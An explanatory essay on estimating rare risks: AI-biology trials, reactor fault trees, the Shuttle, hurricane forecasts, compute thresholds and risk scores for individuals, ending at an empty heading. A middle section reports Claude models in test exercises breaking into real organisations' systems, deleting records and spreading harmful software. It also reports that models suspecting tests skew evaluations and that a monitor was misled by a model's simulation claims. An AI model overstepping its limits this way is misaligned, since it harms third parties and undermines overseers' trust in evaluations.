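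The laboratory result is already partly out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reviews the participants' conversations with the AI and finds that the 2025 models made serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. These mistakes, as well as a lack of practical skill, therefore held the novices back, and a new trial might well find a larger effect. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends repeating such trials about every six months. That would help, but an eight-week trial followed by months of analysis will always describe models that newer ones have replaced.

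GovAI says that nobody yet knows whether trials of this kind overestimate or underestimate the real effect. The participants in this trial had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker might lack, but they could not ask another person for help, as an attacker could.

The result changed estimates of the wider danger only slightly. Parry and colleagues asked the same people how likely it was that humans would cause a large outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. A small change seems about right, because the experiment tested only one of the many steps that lead to such an outbreak.

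### When models under test entered real systems

AI companies regularly test their models with security exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. People had worried that a capable model might get out of such an exercise and attack somebody's real computers. In 2026, several such incidents were recorded. By late July, one of OpenAI's test agents had got out of its exercise and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. McKerchar recounts in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that Anthropic then went back through its own records.

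Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet, and on July 30 it disclosed three incidents in which a model had entered other organisations' systems. It found a fourth in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no other cases as serious. In all four cases the model had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the test environment connected.

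The incidents differed in seriousness. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a similar name to its fictional target and deleted some of its records. An unreleased research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real.

Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, but it withdrew that explanation in September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the incidents to two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which led them to explain away signs that the internet was real, and recklessness, or a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. It found no sign that the models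 had tried to hide what they did or had any goal beyond the exercise.

An experiment prompted the change of mind. Researchers edited the record of the incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, then restarted Mythos 5 from various points in it. The model became more willing to admit that it might do real harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. So its stated belief in a simulation probably did not explain its behaviour, although the first account had assumed it did. Anthropic was judging its own product, and it has since agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation.

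The three incidents disclosed in July involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. When Anthropic built a simulated copy of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The second figure is much higher because the simulation started with the faulty set-up already in place, whereas most of the 141,006 runs probably had no open connection to misuse. The faulty set-up corresponds to the supplier's change of units in the pharmacy example. To predict how many such incidents will happen next year, someone would have to estimate how often companies will make that kind of mistake, and neither figure helps with that.

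### Models that suspect a test

The simulated copy had another weakness. The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in about 30% of runs, each time after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. There, the same models might have held back, or they might have convinced themselves of the same belief as Mythos 5.

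A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort the results in either direction. It will look safer than it is if it behaves well because it thinks someone is watching, and it may look more dangerous if it treats the exercise as a game in which nobody can be hurt. Engineers in other fields rarely have this problem, because test equipment such as a crash-test dummy can't react to being tested.

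Researchers can make a test more realistic, or vary how realistic it looks and see whether the model's behaviour changes, as Anthropic did with the edited records. Reading the model's written reasoning is less dependable. Anthropic found that a new monitor designed to spot reckless behaviour from that reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's talk of a simulation led the monitor to treat the incident as simulated too.

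A test, like a scenario, also covers only situations that somebody thought to create. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed the risk of such serious behaviour, and they had never included an exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no solution within its permitted limits.

### What one demonstration can prove

Critics complain that people read too much into dramatic results from laboratories. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asks whether the disclosures were partly marketing and reports an analyst's point that the break-ins would not have happened without prompting. Anthropic had warned against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents that were not part of a controlled comparison.

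Much of this criticism is justified. The models had instructions to attack something, and they ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. Companies also choose which results to publicise, so a striking story is weak evidence of how the model usually behaves. And three incidents without a comparison group can't show which feature of the models or the tests was responsible.

But a single case is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible, however many tests were run. Anyone who had said that a model would never attack a real company during a test, or would always stop when the evidence showed that its target was real, was wrong. In August the UK institute reported another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the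 institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so such an incident can happen without a faulty connection.

How much a demonstration refutes depends on its conditions. These incidents do not refute the claim that a Claude model would leave other people's systems alone when doing ordinary work for an ordinary user with its safeguards on. Anthropic thinks such incidents are unlikely in ordinary use, and it checked the safeguards against the records of the three main incidents. The filters on one released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three, and the filters that stop dangerous automatic actions in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two.

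## Engineering and statistical models of rare disasters

An experiment such as the pharmacist's can estimate one step of an accident. Estimating how often the whole accident will happen requires an estimate of every step and of how the steps combine. Reactor engineers began doing this on a large scale in the 1970s, because they could not stage the accidents they most wanted to prevent (the condition Häfele called hypotheticality). They calculated the frequency of a large failure from long records of small ones.

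### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree traces what could happen after something goes wrong, such as a power cut at a nuclear plant. It branches at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works. A fault tree works backwards from one failure to its possible causes. Analysts use fault trees to find the probabilities at the branches of an event tree.

Suppose a plant needs electricity to cool its reactor and has diesel generators in case the grid fails. A generator will not start if its fuel line is blocked (0.8% of attempts), its battery is flat (0.7%) or a technician has left a switch in the wrong position (0.5%). Any one of these faults prevents a start, so the analyst adds their rates and gets about 2%. The rates come from maintenance records, which might show, for example, that the fuel line was blocked in 8 of 1,000 test starts.

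With two generators, the path to a meltdown has three steps:

1. The grid fails, which happens about once in ten years (0.1 a year).
2. The first generator does not start (0.02).
3. The second generator does not start (0.02).

The frequency of the whole path is the product:

0.1 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00004 a year

That is once in 25,000 years. Engineers don't have to watch the plant for that long, because they can observe power cuts and generator tests within a few years. A full model adds up the frequencies of many such paths to get the core damage frequency, the expected number of times a year that the reactor's fuel will suffer serious damage. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) explains that dividing 1 by this figure gives the expected time between accidents. The result can sound more reassuring than it should, because if 400 reactors each had an accident once in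 25,000 years, the world would have one about every 62 years.

### Failures that share a cause

Multiplying 0.02 by 0.02 assumes that the two generators fail independently. But they may come from the same manufacturer, burn fuel from the same tank and depend on the same technician. Suppose that one failure in ten has a cause that disables both. Each generator's 2% chance of failure then consists of 0.2% from shared causes and 1.8% from its own. The chance that both fail is 0.002 + (0.018 × 0.018), or about 0.0023, which is almost six times the earlier figure of 0.0004. The estimated frequency of the accident rises to about once in 4,300 years.

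Assuming that failures are independent can also mislead engineers about what to fix. If they were independent, a third generator would make the accident fifty times rarer. Because the generators share some causes of failure, a third would reduce the frequency by only about 14%, and the plant would do better to buy a different make of generator or give each one its own fuel tank.

Whatever causes the power cut may also disable the generators. If a flood that does both comes once in 1,000 years, the accident will happen about once in 800 years, even though every figure in the original calculation was correct. Something similar happened at Fukushima Dai-ichi in Japan in 2011, when an earthquake cut off outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the generators. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* traces this error to the assumption that the event starting an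 accident is independent of the state of the safeguards.

Risk analysts make some allowance for shared causes of failure, but it is usually a fixed fraction, according to *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012). The models also treat each reactor separately, although a tsunami can reach several at once, along with the pools that hold their used fuel.

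### The 1975 reactor estimate

The American government at first relied on expert opinion to estimate the risk of a catastrophic nuclear accident. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes the AEC's admission that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

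By 1971 NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed fault trees, which could be used to calculate the chance of an accident. Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wanted to show the public that serious accidents were very unlikely, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's role as regulator. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team of 60 people that spent three years and about $4 million on the work. Their report, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

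Reactors of the types that Rasmussen's team studied had run for only about 200 reactor-years, with no core melt. By the 3/*n* rule, that record showed only that the rate was probably below 1.5% per reactor-year. The team's estimate was 300 times lower than that limit, and the difference depended entirely on the trees. The team thought its probabilities might be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction. In 1978 a review committee concluded that the margin of error was much wider, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary.

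Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. The accident revived interest in the study, because Rasmussen's team had drawn attention to small leaks and human error when most engineers were worrying about the sudden break of a large pipe. The trees had helped the team identify an important path to an accident, even though its estimated frequency was in doubt.

Sornette and colleagues compared such estimates with the worldwide accident record up to 2011. They counted three accidents with core damage, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. (The count rises to five if the three damaged reactors at Fukushima are counted separately, but those three shared a cause.) At one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, the most cautious figure they took from the models, they expected about one accident. Rasmussen's figure of 1 in 20,000 gives an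 expected number of 0.5 to 0.75 and a 1% to 4% chance of three or more.

The record suggests that the 1975 estimate was too low but doesn't prove it. Rasmussen's team studied only American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl was a very different Soviet design. Without Chernobyl, two accidents remain, and if the estimate were correct, the chance of at least two would be roughly 9% to 17%. The count also ends just after an accident, which makes the rate look higher than it would after a few more years without one. Sornette and colleagues themselves warn against drawing broad conclusions from such small numbers.

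### What small accidents show about large ones

To get more data, Sornette and colleagues used a database of 99 nuclear events between 1952 and 2009 that had killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage. They found that the probability of a loss of at least *S* was proportional to 1/*S*^0.7, so a loss ten times as large was still about a fifth as likely. The curve from the risk studies of the 1970s fell much more steeply, and for losses above $1 billion it gave frequencies about a hundred times lower than the data implied.

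Sornette and colleagues explain the pattern by cascades, in which one failure sets off a worse one. If every failure has a one-in-five chance of setting off another that does ten times as much damage, losses ten times as large will always be about a fifth as common. The expected loss is then very hard to calculate, because it depends almost entirely on the largest loss the analyst considers possible. Losses between $1 billion and $10 billion would be a fifth as common as those between $100 million and $1 billion but ten times as costly, so they would add twice as much to the expected loss. The next range up would add twice as much again.

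The comparison is imperfect because the database includes several kinds of nuclear facilities, while the older curve describes power plants. But *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that nearly all of several other studies of past accidents found that engineering models greatly underestimate the risk.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA's estimates for the Space Shuttle failed more clearly. After the *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, Richard Feynman, a physicist on the investigating commission, asked people at NASA how likely they had thought a disaster was on any one flight. Managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000, while working engineers said about 1 in 100. At the managers' lowest figure, NASA could have expected to lose one shuttle in 274 years of daily launches, but it lost two in 135 flights.

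| Estimate | Experience | Accidents expected | Accidents observed | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study, 1 in 20,000 | 10,000–15,000 reactor-years | 0.5–0.75 | 3 | 1–4% |
| The same, leaving out Chernobyl | At most 10,000–15,000 reactor-years | At most 0.5–0.75 | 2 | At most 9–17% |
| Shuttle managers, 1 in 100,000 | 135 flights | 0.00135 | 2 | About 1 in a million |
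| Shuttle engineers, 1 in 100 | 135 flights | 1.35 | 2 | 39% |

The record of earlier rocket flights also supported the engineers' figure. Feynman described a safety officer's review of nearly 2,900 flights, of which 121, or about 1 in 24, had failed. With careful inspection, a mature rocket might reach a failure rate of 1 in 100, but the officer's data did not support anything close to 1 in 100,000. This statistical risk came from a rough reference class, but it was far more accurate than the managers' figure, which rested on confidence in their own procedures.

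The *Challenger* accident was also a failure with a shared cause. The joint that leaked had two rubber seals, one of them a backup, and the cold that morning stiffened both. Engineers had warned about the cold the night before.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses the *Challenger* case to answer people who say that nobody can assign probabilities to AI disasters. It points out that the shuttle's engineers also lacked large statistical trials and had to rely on qualitative judgment, so the difference from AI is one of degree. The degree matters, though. The shuttle was a new kind of rocket, but earlier rockets had failed often enough to give a rough failure rate. It is much harder to say which past events resemble an AI catastrophe closely enough to provide a similar estimate.

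### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasters are in a much better position because they find out within days whether they were right. The US National Hurricane Center forecasts the path and strength of each active Atlantic tropical storm every six hours, for up to five days ahead. After each season it measures the error of every forecast, often several hundred, and compares these errors with those of a simple statistical baseline that uses only the storm's recent motion and the behaviour of past storms. Forecasters call a method skilful only if it beats that baseline. The center's errors in forecasting a storm's path one to three days ahead have fallen by roughly three-quarters since 1990.

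The center also uses these errors to show how uncertain a forecast is. The cone on its maps is wide enough to have contained the storm's center about two-thirds of the time over the previous five years. A reactor analyst who states a margin of error of five has no comparable set of past errors to base it on.

Forecasters can adopt a method without fully understanding why it works because they constantly check its forecasts against the weather that follows. Google DeepMind's AI model was trained on past weather and storms instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere, and meteorologists had good reason to be cautious when it went into use in 2025. By the end of one season, they had scored enough forecasts to see that it predicted storms' paths better than the established physics-based models. Reactor accidents are so rare that even a century would not provide enough of them to check a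 new reactor model in this way.

Even in meteorology, the evidence covers only what forecasters have checked. A good record of predicting where storms will be in three days does not show that anyone has correctly estimated the height of a once-in-500-years flood in Miami.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A calculated probability is correct only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that allows for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

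P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given that". A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's reasoning is right.

Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and that, if it is, the risk is one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001001

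The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so making the report's calculation more precise would hardly change the answer.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would need retracting if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on them. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had ignored the reactions of one lithium isotope, and the fallout fatally injured a Japanese fisherman.

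Ord and colleagues apply the formula to the fear that a particle accelerator would destroy the Earth. One safety analysis put the risk at less than two in a billion a year, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%. Two other researchers found a real gap in the analysis after the accelerator had been running for five years. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but people on a lucky planet in a dangerous universe would also see that their planet had survived.

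The risk after the correction was lower still, below one in a trillion a year. The case supports Ord and colleagues' claim that experts miss flaws, but it also shows that their formula is hard to use, because P(X|not A) is close to a guess. If most flaws in a safety argument have no bearing on whether the Earth is in danger, P(X|not A) could be nearly as small as the original estimate, and allowing for flaws would barely change the result. Ord and colleagues reply that doubt pushes an extremely low estimate up, since almost any alternative is higher, but this doesn't establish how large the increase should be.

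The formula is still a good reason to distrust extremely small numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which a physicist gave the probability of an accelerator disaster as less than 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a misplaced decimal point in the calculation is dozens of orders of magnitude larger. NRC analysts who assessed five American plants after the 1975 study likewise advised caution about any core damage frequency below 1 in 100,000.

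A second argument can reduce the risk of error if it does not depend on the first. Physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes it made would evaporate. They added that even black holes that did not evaporate would be safe, because stars have survived being struck by particles from space for a very long time. If each argument had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong and the two were independent, the chance that both were wrong would be one in a million. But arguments can share a cause of failure just as generators can, for instance if both rely on the same mistaken theory.

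### Quantitative models of AI risk

An AI system has few components whose failure rates an engineer can look up, and a new version may fail in different ways from the old one. Developers can still use an event tree to describe their safeguards. Suppose a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests, the model answers 1% of those that get through, and a monitor misses 1% of the dangerous answers. If the three failures are independent, one dangerous request in a million will succeed.

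They probably are not. A request written to look like a chemistry student's homework might get past all three, especially if the filter and the monitor are themselves AI models with similar training. Anthropic's new monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in for a similar reason, since it accepted the model's statement that it was in a simulation.

Carpenter and colleagues' model, which combines scenarios with insurers' estimates, avoids the need to describe how a system works inside. Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance formula for total losses up to time *t*:

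X(*t*) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(*t*)

N(*t*) is the number of disasters by that time, and each Z is the loss from one of them. The analyst chooses a rate for the disasters and a range of possible losses, and a computer can then simulate thousands of possible decades. The simulations show how likely losses are to exceed, say, an insurer's reserves, which an expected value alone does not show. For a disaster with a rate of 1% a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 9.5%.

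In its simplest form, the formula assumes that disasters occur independently at a constant rate and that the size of one loss doesn't affect the next. Both assumptions suit house fires better than AI. Millions of people may use copies of the same model, so a single fault could cause losses in many places on the same day. After a severe failure, companies and governments would change what they allow. Carpenter and colleagues develop more flexible versions, but these still rely on underwriters' judgment for the rates.

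### Training compute as a warning sign

Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe from a model's design, so several laws rely on something legislators can measure, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to create a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, when no one can yet test what the model will do.

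Using compute to forecast danger assumes that more compute produces a more capable model and that a more capable model is more dangerous. The first assumption has become much weaker. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic announced that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some of the most capable models of their time, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid improvements in algorithms.

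Most of those models would therefore fall below California's threshold, though some could still exceed the European one. The announcement does not cover every model. In a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOPs. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower figure would burden smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the proposed cutoff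 about 100 times below the 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models. Four days after Sacks spoke, Anthropic announced that most of this year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, which makes that gap look smaller, at least for Claude. His objection about cost still stands, because a lower threshold will cover more models from companies with smaller legal teams.

Any fixed threshold also goes out of date. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by about a factor of three each year between 2012 and 2023. Its own analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 gives a yearly factor of 16 to 60. The earlier estimate covers only pretraining, in which a model first learns to predict text, while the later one includes the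 training that follows. At the slower rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 10²⁵ after about two years. At the faster rates, this would take seven to ten months. The range is too wide to set a timetable for revising the law, but even the slowest rate would make a threshold obsolete within a few years.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested using pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to set common limits that developers would not cross until they could monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the data but sees drawbacks in such a limit. Pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. For example, three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same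 loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. A limit on loss alone could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety problems.

Anthropic would rather combine several measurements, including what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributed to building it. These reflect the danger more directly than a count of computing operations, but they are harder to make and come after the model has been trained. Compute is therefore still useful as an easy first screen for choosing which models to examine more closely. But a compute threshold cannot show that a model below it is safe, or give the probability that a model above it will cause harm.

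### Unlisted pathways, people and changed conditions

A tree includes only the branches its analysts thought of. After 1975, operating experience revealed a way for the seals on a reactor's cooling pumps to fail and start an accident, as well as links between systems that Rasmussen's team had not fully recognised. It also revealed new ways for operators to stop an accident before the core was damaged. Models can therefore omit ways to stop accidents as well as ways for them to happen, although analysts have more reason to worry about the missing accidents.

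Human behaviour is harder to model than equipment failure. Standard reactor models include operators' mistakes but not sabotage, and according to Sornette and colleagues they assume that a plant has a good safety culture. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American campaign group, complains that risk assessments assume plants always follow the rules, have no design faults and suffer no damage from age, all of which operating records contradict. With AI, some people will deliberately look for weaknesses in the safeguards. A filter that stops 99% of ordinary dangerous requests may stop none from someone who has spent a week learning how to get past it, so its failure rate in a test, unlike a fuel line's, is not a fixed property.

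People also respond to accidents and to the models. After Chernobyl, the rate of nuclear events in Sornette and colleagues' data fell by about 70%, probably because the industry improved its safety measures. An estimate based on earlier failures would then have been too high. Risk can also rise, for example when a company uses an AI system for tasks that its tests never covered.

Sornette and colleagues want analysts to keep correcting their models with incidents and near misses instead of waiting for disasters. Ord and colleagues also recommend checking whether a model correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. AI companies could do this now by predicting how often their agents will break the rules in the next 100,000 test runs and then publishing the actual count.

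## Risk scores that predict what a person will do

Models of rare disasters forecast what may happen to a reactor, a spacecraft or a whole country. Governments and companies also use predictive risk to make decisions about individuals. A model scores how likely a person is to reoffend, neglect a child or commit fraud, and an authority acts on the score.

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) use the term "predictive optimization" for decisions about a person that are based on a machine-learning forecast of that person's future. The term excludes software that applies a fixed income limit to benefit claims, because it forecasts nothing, and software that selects streets for police to patrol, because it scores places rather than people. They searched 387 articles, reports and web pages and found 47 likely examples of predictive optimization.

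### From an outcome to an action

Since August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a score to help decide which reports about children to investigate. The process has five steps:

1. The authority chooses an outcome it wants to prevent, in this case the maltreatment of a child.
2. The developers choose something in the records to stand in for that outcome, because nobody has a full record of maltreatment. In Allegheny it is a judge's order, within two years of the report, to remove the child from home.
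3. The developers train a model on past cases to find out which facts about a family tended to precede a removal.
4. The authority sets a threshold. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the county's guidelines strongly encourage staff to investigate the highest-scoring cases.
5. Somebody acts on the score, here by sending an investigator to the family.

Removal is an imperfect stand-in for harm because judges never remove some abused children and remove some other children by mistake. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the score as the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order a removal. But the county's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as the likelihood that a child will experience harm. A parent who read only the web page would think the score predicts harm itself, which the county cannot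 fully observe.

COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial, has a similar problem. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the developers can only train the model on arrests. Arrests also depend on where the police look, so the tool could predict arrests accurately and still exaggerate the danger from people in heavily policed areas.

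### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose that an authority scores 10,000 people, and that 1% of them, or 100, will do the thing it fears. The tool flags 80% of these people and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else:

- 100 × 0.8 = 80 people rightly flagged
- 9,900 × 0.1 = 990 people wrongly flagged

The tool flags 1,070 people in all, and only 80 of them, about 7.5%, are true cases. There are more than 12 wrong flags for every right one. The developers could still truthfully advertise that the tool classifies 90% of people correctly. (A tool that flagged nobody would classify 99% correctly.)

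A flagged person is 7.5 times as likely as the average person to do what the score predicts, and among the 8,930 people without a flag, only 20, or 0.2%, will do it. Whether a 7.5% chance justifies acting depends on the action, since it could be high enough to justify offering a family help but far too low to justify putting someone in jail.

The result also depends on the base rate. If 10% of the people were going to do the thing, 47% of the flags would be right, but if only 0.1% were, fewer than 1% of the flags would be right. Wang and colleagues give a real example, the Public Safety Assessment, which American courts also use before trial. Its developers drew on 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions, but in some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those cases. Courts there detain too many people if they rely on the original thresholds.

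### What moving the threshold does

An authority that wants fewer than 990 wrong flags can raise the threshold, but it will miss more true cases. For example, a higher threshold might catch 50% of true cases and wrongly flag 2% of everyone else, while a lower one might catch 95% and wrongly flag 30%.

| Threshold | True cases flagged | True cases missed | People wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
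|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 5 | 2,970 | 3% |
| Middle | 80 | 20 | 990 | 7.5% |
| High | 50 | 50 | 198 | 20% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 30 more true cases but wrongly flags 792 more people, or about 26 for each extra case. Lowering it from middle to low wrongly flags 132 more people for each extra case. The middle threshold is therefore the best of the three only if missing a case is between 26 and 132 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone.

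That ratio is a judgment about values, so no amount of data about defendants or families can supply it. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, complains that most studies of these tools avoid the question. He describes an exception, a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of various crimes and spending various periods in jail. People thought even short periods in jail were so bad that, by Stevenson and Mayson's reckoning, no existing tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify detaining them. Answers to such hypothetical questions are rough, but a court that sets a threshold without them still assumes some ratio.

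A single threshold can also spread the errors unevenly. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. This can happen even if flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both groups. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in one group will reoffend and 200 of 1,000 in another. In both groups the tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags will reoffend. It therefore wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people in the first group who won't reoffend (40%), but only 80 of the 800 in the second (10%). An imperfect tool can't make all three percentages equal for groups that reoffend at different rates.

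### Child welfare in Allegheny County and Colorado

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report of child abuse, so staff use the tool only for other reports, such as neglect or truancy. The county commissioned researchers at Stanford University to compare about 31,000 children reported before the county introduced the tool with about 20,000 reported from late 2019 to early 2021. The county's summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), reports that the chance of an investigation rose by 2 percentage points. Staff investigated low-scoring children less often and high-scoring children more often. Judges removed fewer of the investigated children from their homes over the next six months.

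It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the tool, because the pandemic began and the county changed other policies in the same period. For instance, the share of investigated children for whom the county opened a case fell by 20%, but it also fell by 18% among abuse reports, for which staff did not use the tool. The gap between Black and white children narrowed by about a third in investigations and closed in removals, though neither change was statistically significant. However, *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a study which found that the tool's predictions alone would have led to racially biased decisions, and that staff reduced the bias by overriding them. Both findings could be correct, since the county evaluated staff and tool together.

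*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides better evidence, from a randomised trial of a similar tool in a Colorado county. Between November 2020 and March 2022, teams of about five social workers decided whether to investigate reports about 4,681 children. The teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for about half of the families, chosen at random. Even the highest score, 20, meant only a 48% predicted chance of being removed from home within two years.

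Grimon and Mills judged the results by hospital records, which the child welfare agency does not control. An index of harm, based on six kinds of hospital visit that often go with maltreatment, was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores the teams could see (p = 0.046). Admissions for injuries were 21% lower (p = 0.068). Both p-values are close to the conventional cut-off of 0.05, so the benefit is probable but not certain. The trial also belongs to a research programme led by the tool's designers.

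The teams investigated about as many high-scoring children as before but chose better among the families at each score level, rather than simply investigating the children with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summed up a family's history, so the team could concentrate on the new allegation, which the model did not take into account. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and likewise found that the caseworkers ignored middling scores, noticed extreme ones and rarely changed a decision to match the score.

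The trial also shows why policymakers should recheck these findings from time to time. Allegheny County's summary cites an early version of the study as evidence that the tool significantly reduced disparities in children's hospital visits. Grimon and Mills have since corrected a software error, and in their February 2026 version the reduction is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

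Allegheny County still uses its tool and has advised other places on building their own. Oregon dropped a similar one in 2022 after journalists reported concerns about racial bias in Allegheny's.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using a model to pick out childcare benefit claims that might be fraudulent. By the end of the decade, officials had wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of fraud, and some ended up hundreds of thousands of euros in debt. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

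Wang and colleagues attribute the accusations to the algorithm, but 30,000 is not the number of parents it wrongly flagged. Officials also investigated whole childcare agencies and everyone who used them. The model made it easier to suspect people, and suspicion could be ruinous because the rules let officials demand a full year's benefit back over a small mistake in the paperwork. Narayanan mainly blames the lack of a working appeal. This seems right, because a fraud score is partly a guess about something a person has already done. Officials could have checked that guess against receipts before they acted, which they couldn't do with a forecast of neglect.

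The government is still paying for the damage. By the start of 2026 it had fully assessed nearly all the parents' claims and was settling requests for extra damages, according to its progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Some children of accused parents had been in foster care. The government had promised to review all those cases, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that it would not do so for now. On November 25 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Three members of parliament raised the ruling with the government in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

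Compensation involves the same trade-off as a fraud score. A generous test misses few real victims but also accepts people who were not victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that the newspaper NRC found at least 20,000 such parents. Each received €30,000 or more, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie* (2026), so the total is at least €600 million. These payments also delayed help for real victims. The ministry is not asking for the money back.

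### The case against predictive optimization

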